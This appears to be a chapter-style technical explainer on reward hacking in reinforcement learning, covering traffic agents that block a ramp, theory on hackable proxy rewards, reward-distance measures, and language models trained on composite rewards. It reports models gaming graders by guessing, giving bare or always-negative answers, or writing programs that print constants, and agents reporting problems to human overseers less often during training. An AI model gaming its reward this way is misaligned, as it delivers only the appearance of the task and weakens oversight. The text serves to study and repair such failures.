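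Overtaking in a race clearly creates this kind of conflict. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) learned reward weights for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from examples of driving ranked by how aggressive or timid they were. The standard reward gave overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each. For aggressive driving, the learned weights were 2.7 for overtaking and almost zero for collisions, and for timid driving they were zero and 2.4. Against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, the aggressive cars had more collisions than cars with the standard reward but didn't finish significantly higher. The timid cars had fewer collisions and finished further back. The rankings were based only on the learning car's style, so the weights didn't account for how collisions affected the other drivers.

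## Comparing a proxy with the intended goal in simulated traffic

Adding up returns by hand covers only the outcomes a designer thinks of. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead trained agents on a proxy reward and scored them on a second reward that represented the intended goal. They tested nine proxies across four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In the best-known case, cars learned to block a motorway ramp because this raised the average speed.

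### Why blocking the ramp raises the average speed

On the merging road, cars from a ramp join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can but slow down when they get close to the car in front. The trained policy controls the acceleration of the remaining cars. It observes the position and speed of each of these cars and of its neighbours in front and behind.

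The intended reward favours short travel times and little acceleration. The proxy replaces travel time with average speed. In a version of this task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), both rewards have three terms, weighted 1, 1 and 0.1, and differ only in the first. The other two terms are for acceleration and the gap to the car in front.

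Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to brake. Because highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck.

Average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp each have a kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 travel at 9 metres per second and arrive after 111 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the others speed up to 11 metres per second and arrive after 91 seconds, but the two stopped cars are still waiting when the simulation ends after ten minutes. Stopping the ramp cars therefore raises the average speed from 9 to 9.9 metres per second, but also raises the average travel time from 111 to 142 seconds. This happens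 because a stopped car's travel time keeps growing after its speed has reached zero.

Travel time reveals the problem only if the simulation runs long enough. If it lasted less than about five minutes, blocking the ramp would shorten the average travel time too. In an average, a small gain for many cars can outweigh a large loss for a few, so a designer who cares about the longest wait needs a separate term for it.

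### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the policy networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower intended reward. In four of these five cases the drop was sudden, because networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy that raised the proxy and sharply lowered the intended reward. Smaller networks behaved acceptably, so testing them would have given designers little warning.

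The researchers also varied the agents' capability in ways other than model size. In the traffic task, they rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the intended reward fell, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the intended one.

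More capability wasn't always harmful. With another Atari proxy, which rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game.

### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by the kind of mistake the designer made. The traffic tasks include all three kinds.

| Error | Traffic proxy | Did larger networks lower the intended reward? |
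|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

The same mistakes are easy to make with a team of delivery robots. Suppose the intended reward deducts one point for each minute of average delivery time and 10 points for each collision.

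- **Wrong weights:** The designer subtracts only 1 per collision. A shortcut that saves 3 minutes and causes one more collision now gains 2 instead of losing 7.
- **Wrong measure:** The designer rewards the robots' average speed instead of short delivery times. Robots can then earn more by taking a long, clear route than a short, crowded one.
- **Wrong scope:** The designer counts collisions only in the main aisle, where the cameras are. Robots can then drive recklessly in the side aisles.

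The same categories apply to the earlier cases. The city-driving reward gave crashes far too little weight, the fairness score used distance travelled, which is a doubtful measure, and a penalty that covers only a car's own collisions is too narrow in scope. The categories overlap, since leaving out the side aisles has the same effect as giving their collisions a weight of zero.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

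Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, improving the proxy can never make the intended return worse, and the pair is unhackable.

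In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. The owner values always cleaning just the kitchen at 1 and cleaning just the attic half the time at 0.5, while the proxy gives them 0 and 0.5. This reversal is possible because the proxy gives cleaning the kitchen the same score as doing nothing, although the owner prefers a clean kitchen. If the robot usually does nothing but has a small chance of doing something the proxy rewards, its proxy score is higher than if it cleaned the kitchen, even though the owner would still prefer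 the clean kitchen.

The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if

- both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or
- one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

The theorem holds for any finite set of states and actions, however the environment behaves. It also holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. Other unhackable pairs always exist for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, but most learning methods try actions at random and so don't stay within such a list.

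For a weighted sum, even a slightly wrong weight therefore usually makes the proxy hackable. Suppose the intended reward is deliveries minus 10 times collisions, and the proxy uses a weight of 9. A change that brings 19 more deliveries and 2 more collisions lowers the intended reward by 1 and raises the proxy by 1. The exceptions are tasks where the wrong weight doesn't change how the policies rank, for instance because every policy has the same number of collisions.

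However, a small error in a weight can do only limited damage. Here the intended reward equals the proxy minus the number of collisions, so a change that raises the proxy can lower the intended reward by no more than the number of added collisions. If a day's collisions can rise by at most 5, the loss is less than 5. If the designer had left collisions out of the proxy entirely, the limit would be ten times as high.

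Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also counts behaviour that scores low on the proxy but high on the intended goal, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

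Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so it is more useful to measure how far a proxy is from the intended reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to calculate this distance without training an agent. The measure, EPIC, removes potential-based shaping from both rewards, puts them on the same scale and then calculates how far apart they are.

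To illustrate the steps, suppose one car is either on the ramp or on the highway. It can always stay or switch, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The intended reward subtracts 4 for waiting on the ramp. A second version of this reward adds shaping with a potential of 4 on the highway. The proxy subtracts 4 for merging, because merging slows other cars.

| Move | Intended | Intended, with shaping | Proxy | Both intended versions after step 1 | Proxy after step 1 |
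|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the ramp | −4 | −4 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Merge | 0 | 2 | −4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Return to the ramp | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay on the highway | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

**Step 1: remove the shaping.** For a move from state s to state s′, calculate

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m is the average reward of all moves from a state and M is the average of m over the states. For the intended reward, m is −2 on the ramp and 0 on the highway, so M is −1. Merging then gets 0 + 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Shaping changes the reward and the averages by amounts that cancel, which is why both intended versions give the same column.

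**Step 2** normalises each column by subtracting its mean, which is already zero here, and dividing by the column's overall size. Multiplying a reward by ten then makes no difference.

In step 3, EPIC calculates the distance between the two rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two columns. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The distance between the two intended versions is 0, but it would be 0.51 without step 1. The proxy's correlation with the intended reward is −0.87, so its distance is 0.97, almost the maximum. A milder mistake, giving the correct reward an extra penalty of 1 for merging, produces a distance of only 0.04.

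The measure can also detect differences between rewards that do not show in a trained policy's behavior. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for crossing a small grid that lead to the same route if every move succeeds. The distance between the rewards is 0.27 because one includes a cliff, which an agent that might slip should keep away from.

### What a small distance assures

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which here means the intended return lost by following the proxy's best policy instead of the best policy. It is at most

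16 × K × (size of the intended reward) × distance/(1 − γ).

K must be large if the best policies make moves that are rare in the sample used for the comparison. In the example with the extra merging penalty, K = 4 for a car that starts on the ramp and the intended reward has a size of 2, so the limit on the loss is about 11. But even waiting on the ramp forever would lose only 8, and the actual loss is zero because both rewards favour merging at once and staying on the highway. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be far too loose to be useful for a particular proxy.

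The choice of sample also matters in practice. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a place that agents rarely visit. Measured on random movements, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned reward that trained agents almost as well as the true one. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. Adding an expert's movements to the sample raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. Similarly, a sample of traffic in which no car ever stops on the ramp would be of little use for judging a policy that blocks it.

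*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a very broad sample also has a drawback, because EPIC then evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are unreliable.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The steps are the same, but the first also removes differences in how a reward is divided among the random outcomes of an action. For example, if merging succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to a reward of 2 for every success. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

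STARC also limits the loss from above and below. If training moves from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high, the intended return falls by at most

U × (best return − worst return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The limit also covers training that stops halfway, whereas the limit by Gleave and colleagues applied only to the best policies.

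Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are less accurate in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The method still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

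Both measures need the intended reward in numerical form. If designers write it down wrongly, a distance of zero only means that the proxy has the same mistake.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove their guarantees for a single agent and leave the multi-agent case to future work. As with potential-based shaping, the guarantees apply to each agent in a game only while the others' policies stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium of the proxy game, a small distance between the proxy and intended rewards therefore means that no agent could increase its intended reward much by changing its policy alone.

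But a small distance doesn't ensure that teams learn the same equilibrium. The distance between the helpful and harmful potentials in Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game is zero, yet they led to different outcomes.

### Trusting the proxy only near ordinary driving

Average speed is a reasonable sign of good traffic when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on a reference policy, which imitates human drivers in the traffic task. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if that reward has a positive correlation r with the intended reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes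 this definition as less strict than that of Skalse, Howe and colleagues.

The correlation between a proxy and the intended goal depends on the driving policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed was correlated with shorter travel times under the human-like policy. Pan and colleagues, who measured whole episodes from policies in training, found that the same kind of proxy was negatively correlated with the intended reward on the merging road. Most of their other proxies were positively correlated with the intended reward, but some of these still led to reward hacking.

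Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

intended gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

The quantity χ² measures how much more often situations that are rare under the reference policy occur under the new one. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy. If a new policy raises this to 2%, χ² is 0.01, but if it raises it to 50%, χ² is 24. If cars never stop there under the reference policy but do under the new one, the theorem gives no assurance.

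With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the intended reward must rise by at least 0.41. With the same proxy gain and χ² = 5, it could fall by 0.43. The training method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty that grows with √χ². The table gives the median intended reward in traffic over five training runs.

| Policy | Intended reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human-like reference | −2.28 |
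| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for reaching different states | −2.18 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for different states and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 |

A policy trained on the proxy alone was about 25 times as bad as human-like driving. The best penalty achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the intended reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising changes in the states a policy reaches, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In the traffic simulation, however, penalising changes in states alone hardly improved on the reference policy, while penalising changes in actions did much better.

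These figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the intended reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A designer who had that reward could train on it directly instead of using a proxy.

A trusted policy can also help detect bad ones. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. For the proxy based on average speed, two detectors that averaged these differences scored a bad policy higher than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences reached 71%. On another road, where the lanes narrow from four to one, both averaging detectors reached 89%. No detector worked well on every task, so designers would need to know in advance which kind of failure to expect.

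### Training against the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues train on one proxy and penalise unusual behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng, whose paper appeared in April 2026, instead consider every reward that has the correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. The agent looks for the policy that does best if the true reward turns out to be the least favourable of these. They show that this amounts to maximising

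rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, this guarantees a gain of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, slightly more than the 0.41 from the earlier theorem.

A second version restricts the unknown reward to a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the next car. The designer can use the weights least favourable to the policy to find the term that makes it most vulnerable. This version suits composite rewards, but it helps only if the list of features is right.

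On traffic and other tasks, both versions did better than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues under the least favourable reward and remained competitive on the intended reward. For a broader test, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels. In traffic, the general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, while the version with known features did best near r = 0.3. When the test used features that were missing from training, such as travel time, the general version did only slightly worse, but the version with known features lost its advantage.

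Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how unusual each situation is. Both methods train a second network to make these estimates. The original method trained this network too little, so the policy still entered situations that the reference policy never did. Training the network longer made the original method more robust too.

The worst-case scores favour the new method to some extent, since they measure what it was trained to improve. They also depend on r, which designers can't calculate without the intended reward. The researchers tried several values of r and, for traffic, chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case return. At that value the guarantee applies only in a narrow range. For a proxy gain of 1, χ² must be at least 1, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below about 1.10. The guarantee no longer holds if the true correlation is lower than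 the assumed one.

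## An easy term defeating a hard one in language-model training

The traffic proxies failed because they misstated the goal. A composite reward can also fail when every term measures something useful, if one term is much easier to earn than another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for answers that were correct and short, and the models learned to guess. Their study concerns a single model answering prompts, not a team, but the argument applies to any reward that adds an easy term to a hard one, such as a term for even shares added to a term for finished deliveries.

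### Rewarding correct and short answers

In the main maths test, an answer earns one reward for being correct and an equal reward for being shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). The model is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which it writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

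One test problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on correctness alone, worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it used 8 tokens and gave only an incorrect answer, 1.

### Why guessing earns more than working

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which there are three ways to respond:

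- **Neither:** the response earns no reward.
- **Guess:** the response is always short, and it is correct with probability η.
- **Work:** the response is both correct and short with probability η. Otherwise, it is correct but long with probability ρ, and earns nothing if it fails.

The table gives the outcomes for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, with each reward worth 1.

| Response | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither | Expected sum |
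|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Work | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 |

Guessing and working earn both rewards equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − η, a guess always earns one reward and work earns one with probability ρ. The gap is therefore

(1 − η) − (1 − η)ρ = (1 − η)(1 − ρ),

which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 here. Working gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%, yet guessing earns more.

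The theorem covers symmetric rules, meaning those that give the same total when the two rewards are swapped. It also requires that earning one reward gives a higher total than earning none, and that earning the second never lowers the total. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof uses the property that an answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so guessing has a higher average advantage than working at every stage of training.

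In one calculation, the model initially works 45% of the time and guesses 5%. Working becomes more common at first because it earns more reward than doing neither. Guessing then slowly replaces it, passing 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem describes the average update, not the random updates of real training, and it applies only to the long run. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one calculation needed a million updates. The theorem also assumes that working earns both rewards no more often than guessing does. If working produced a correct and short answer 30% of the time, with ρ still at 0.9, its expected sum would be 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23, more than the 1.10 for guessing. A model that can learn to write short solutions may therefore escape the trap, so the theorem alone isn't enough to predict what real models will do.

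### When the easy choice counts as hacking

Whether guessing is reward hacking depends on what the designers want. Li and colleagues, who build on the definition of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, count it as hacking if the intended reward ranks working higher. If the designers care only about correctness, guessing counts as hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If they value correctness at w_P and brevity at a smaller w_A, it counts when

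ρ × w_P > w_A.

If the designers value the two terms at 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities in the table make guessing worth 0.19 and working worth 0.83, so guessing is reward hacking. Guessing would be the better choice, and the designers would have no reason to object to it, if they really valued the two terms equally.

The failure is thus partly due to wrong weights, as with the proxy whose penalty for changing lanes was too small. In the simplified model, a training method that follows the expected reward would choose working if the weight on brevity were less than ρ times the weight on correctness. GRPO does not always respond to weights this way.

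### What the trained models did

The experiments used five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Besides brevity, the researchers tested a deliberate grading flaw that rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

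| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
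| Extra reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When the reward terms were added with equal weight, the model filled in a bare answer template in one test and put a minus sign on everything in the other. Its guesses in the brevity test still scored higher than the untrained model's answers, so a designer who compared only those two models would have seen an improvement. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens per answer with a limit of 512, so it probably often reached the limit before finishing.

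In programming tasks, the extra reward was for speed. When the time limit for earning it was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, 98% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs exited immediately and its pass@4 fell to zero. When the limit was 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could meet, pass@4 was 0.096, compared with 0.325 when only correctness was rewarded. Some of the fast programs printed a constant without reading the input.

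Llama-3.1-8B avoided this collapse when trained on the equal sum with a limit of 128 tokens. It kept reasoning within the limit and lost accuracy compared with training on correctness alone, but far less than the models that guessed. This fits the exception to the theorem, in which reasoning can earn both rewards fairly often.

### Why a smaller weight only delayed the collapse

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel a reward term's weight. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, two of them are short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The average score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each short answer has an advantage of 0.075/0.0433 = 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, the numerator and denominator are both five times larger, so the advantage is still 1.73. The weight makes a difference only in groups that contain a correct answer, and hard problems produce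 few of those.

In calculations where no answer could be both correct and short, any brevity weight below the correctness weight was safe if ρ was at least 0.75. At ρ = 0.2, guessing won even when the brevity weight was a thousandth of the correctness weight. A training set contains both kinds of problem, so a single brevity weight would have to be safe for the hardest ones.

With Qwen3-1.7B and the reward for negative answers, the researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. Qwen3-4B did not collapse at a weight of 0.1, perhaps because it solves more problems and so has fewer groups without a correct answer. It is unclear whether longer training would have changed this. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the equal sum matched correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell to an accuracy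 of 0.044.

### Why normalising each reward did not help

Another method, MO-GRPO, applies the subtraction and division to each reward separately and then adds the results. This prevents a reward with larger numbers from dominating. But correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1, so the problem here did not come from a difference in scale.

Separate normalisation can even increase the advantage of a rare wrong guess. In a group of eight answers, six might be correct but long, one long and wrong, and one a short wrong guess. Under the plain sum, the six correct answers and the guess all score 1 and have the same advantage, 0.38. With separate normalisation, the guess gets −1.73 for being wrong and +2.65 for being the only short answer, a total of +0.91. Each correct answer gets +0.58 for being correct and −0.38 for being long, a total of only +0.20.

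The theorem does not cover this method. In the simplified model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, working can persist despite occasional guesses once η exceeds about 0.18, and which response prevails then depends on the starting point. In the experiments, training with separate normalisation collapsed on both Qwen models in both maths tests and gave lower accuracy than the untrained model in both programming tests.

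A self-adjusting weight on the length term also failed. Like the multiplier for a cap on collisions, it rose until half of the answers were short, then fell. It reached zero within about 20 steps of meeting that target, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. A model that almost always guesses has few longer solutions to learn from, so removing the pressure for short answers may come too late.

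### Paying the extra reward only for correct answers

The repair that Li and colleagues propose is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. They call the method trust-anchored gating. With P and A standing for the primary and extra rewards, each 0 or 1, the total is

P × (1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a correct short answer scores 1. With the earlier probabilities, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1, and working has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. A second theorem shows that training now moves towards working from any starting point if λ > 0, ρ > 0 and η < 1.

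Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 with this conditional credit, compared with 0.220 with the equal sum. Its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness-only training, but its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower. The choice of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ rose from 0.25 to 4.

The gate did not prevent wrong answers from becoming short. At λ = 1, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short and wrong, and 16% were short and correct. The model has to set the length of an answer before it can determine whether the answer will be correct, so rewarding brevity on correct answers also shortens wrong ones.

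Crediting only answers that are both correct and short failed the brevity test, with a pass@4 of 0.219. A correct but long solution then earns nothing, so working through the problem loses its advantage over guessing.

The method also chooses which reward to treat as primary. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model's behaviour least, because a large change may indicate a shortcut. It picked correctness every time, and the extra rewards changed behaviour 2.8 to 23 times as much. The approach assumes that at least one reward has no shortcuts that are rare in the original model's behaviour. Even then, the reward that changes the model least may not be the one that matters. If a model is already polite but poor at maths, for example, politeness might cause the smallest change. Designers who know their main goal can choose the primary reward themselves.

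### A gate needs the right condition

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, the study in which extra weight on one quality failed to improve that quality, already used a kind of gate. Its models turned written descriptions into business process diagrams. A diagram earned a weighted sum of scores for following the notation's rules, being easy to read and matching the description only if it was valid; otherwise it earned −1 or, in one version, 0.

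With the zero version, Qwen 2.5 14B produced nearly the same simple structure for every description. Readability rose from 0.923 to 0.964, while rule-following fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and the match with the description fell from 0.567 to 0.547. The gate didn't prevent this because it required only validity, which a simple template satisfies. The researchers think the −1 penalty had helped keep the diagrams varied.

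Raising a term's weight was an equally unreliable way to raise its score. When Llama 3.1 8B trained with 60% of the weight on rule-following instead of a third, its rule-following score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. On Qwen, more weight on readability raised readability by 0.023 but lowered rule-following by 0.079. Llama's rule-following score differed by 0.059 between two runs with mathematically identical rewards, so only the larger effects are convincing.

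A search agent is closer to the brevity case. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward added scores for overlap with the correct answer and for using the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent a second collapse.

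Verma then multiplied all the extra terms by a gate that is closed for a wrong answer and opens gradually to 0.73 for a perfect one. In later tests, training on the plain sum without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results. Training on answer overlap alone collapsed and led to excessive searching, so the extra terms were useful. Some of the book's evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, too few to distinguish similar versions.

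Verma warns that a gate also blocks all the extra feedback if the model almost never succeeds. A beginner wolf that catches a sheep in 2% of its chases would learn little from a bonus that depended on a catch.

Applying a gate to penalties creates another risk, because a wrong answer now incurs no penalty for wasted searches, while a perfect answer incurs 73% of it. If the penalties exceeded the other extras by more than 1/0.73 = 1.37, a perfect answer would score below a wrong one.

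### Teams of language models

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s^3*, avoid that problem with a limit on the penalty. They train teams of four copies of a small language model, which decide for themselves when to send and read messages. All the agents receive

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × c),

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, and any success earns at least 0.75.

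Jha and colleagues penalize token use only when a team succeeds, because penalizing failures too would reward a losing team for giving up early. If the penalty always applied, a team that used its full token allowance and succeeded with probability p would earn p − 0.25 on average, while a team that quit at once would earn nearly 0. Trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 25%. Under their formula, trying earns 0.75p on average, which is better than quitting whenever there is any chance of success.

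In one task, each agent knew a private number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. In the other, the agents searched separate copies of the same maze for its exit and could tell one another which branches they had tried. The researchers compared the teams with single models that had matched training and token budgets. In the first task, teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative, which must therefore have solved fewer than 4%, so the ratio partly reflects how badly it did. In the maze, communication almost halved repeated work and raised success by up to 9.4 percentage points over independent attempts.

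Rewarding each agent only for its own success undermined cooperation, which supports using a shared reward. The main comparisons don't include a version that also penalizes failing teams, so the argument for applying the penalty only to successful teams relies on the arithmetic.

Extra terms can also help a team without being gated. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents for their answers and for individual statements and requests that a program can check. This worked better than rewarding only the team's final result. *DecArena* (2026) trains agents on partial correctness combined with the cost of interaction, but judges them mainly by whether they complete the whole task and reports the costs separately. If an easy term had dominated training, the success rate would therefore be low.

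### Fairness and safety terms behind a gate

A short answer has no value if it is wrong, so a reward can withhold credit for brevity until the answer is correct. Some fairness terms likewise have no value if the task isn't done. Suppose a robot team earns 1 for completing its deliveries and 1 for travelling equal distances. A team that stands still always earns the second reward, for a total of 1. If a working team completes the deliveries in 80% of episodes and travels equal distances in 15%, it earns only 0.95 on average. With conditional credit at λ = 1, standing still earns nothing and working earns at least 0.4. The ratio and product rewards have a similar effect.

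The gate would not stop robots from walking in circles before they finish, because a completed delivery with equal distances still receives twice the reward of one with unequal distances. Inequality also has no effect on the reward whenever the team fails. Patients who always wait longest for treatment do so even on days when the hospital misses its targets, so a term meant to protect them should apply on those days too.

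Conditional credit works poorly for collision penalties. Suppose a delivery earns 5 points and a collision subtracts 1 point. A careful plan delivers in 60% of episodes and never collides, so it averages 3 points. A reckless plan delivers in 65% of episodes and collides in the other 35%. If the penalty applies only to successful deliveries, the reckless plan averages 3.25 points, more than the careful plan, but if the penalty always applies, it averages only 2.90. Raising a conditional penalty to 10 creates another problem, because a robot that has already collided would lose 5 points by delivering its parcel and nothing by abandoning it.

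Designers could reverse the gate and give credit for deliveries only in episodes without a collision. Suppose an episode earns 0 if there is a collision, 1 if there is neither a collision nor a delivery, and 1 + λ if there is a safe delivery. An attempt with probability p of a safe delivery and c of a collision then has an expected reward of 1 + λp − c, which is higher than the reward for standing still when λp > c. At λ = 1, trying has the higher expected reward even if 40% of attempts end in a collision and 41% in a safe delivery. The gate still lets deliveries offset collisions at a fixed rate, which a separate cap on collisions avoids.

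Reporting a problem to a person may require a team to stop its task, so a reporting bonus that depended on finishing would come too late. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward for results, under a time limit. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused harmful actions throughout training, but in two of three scenarios they reported problems to human overseers less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. They plan to test a reward for reporting.
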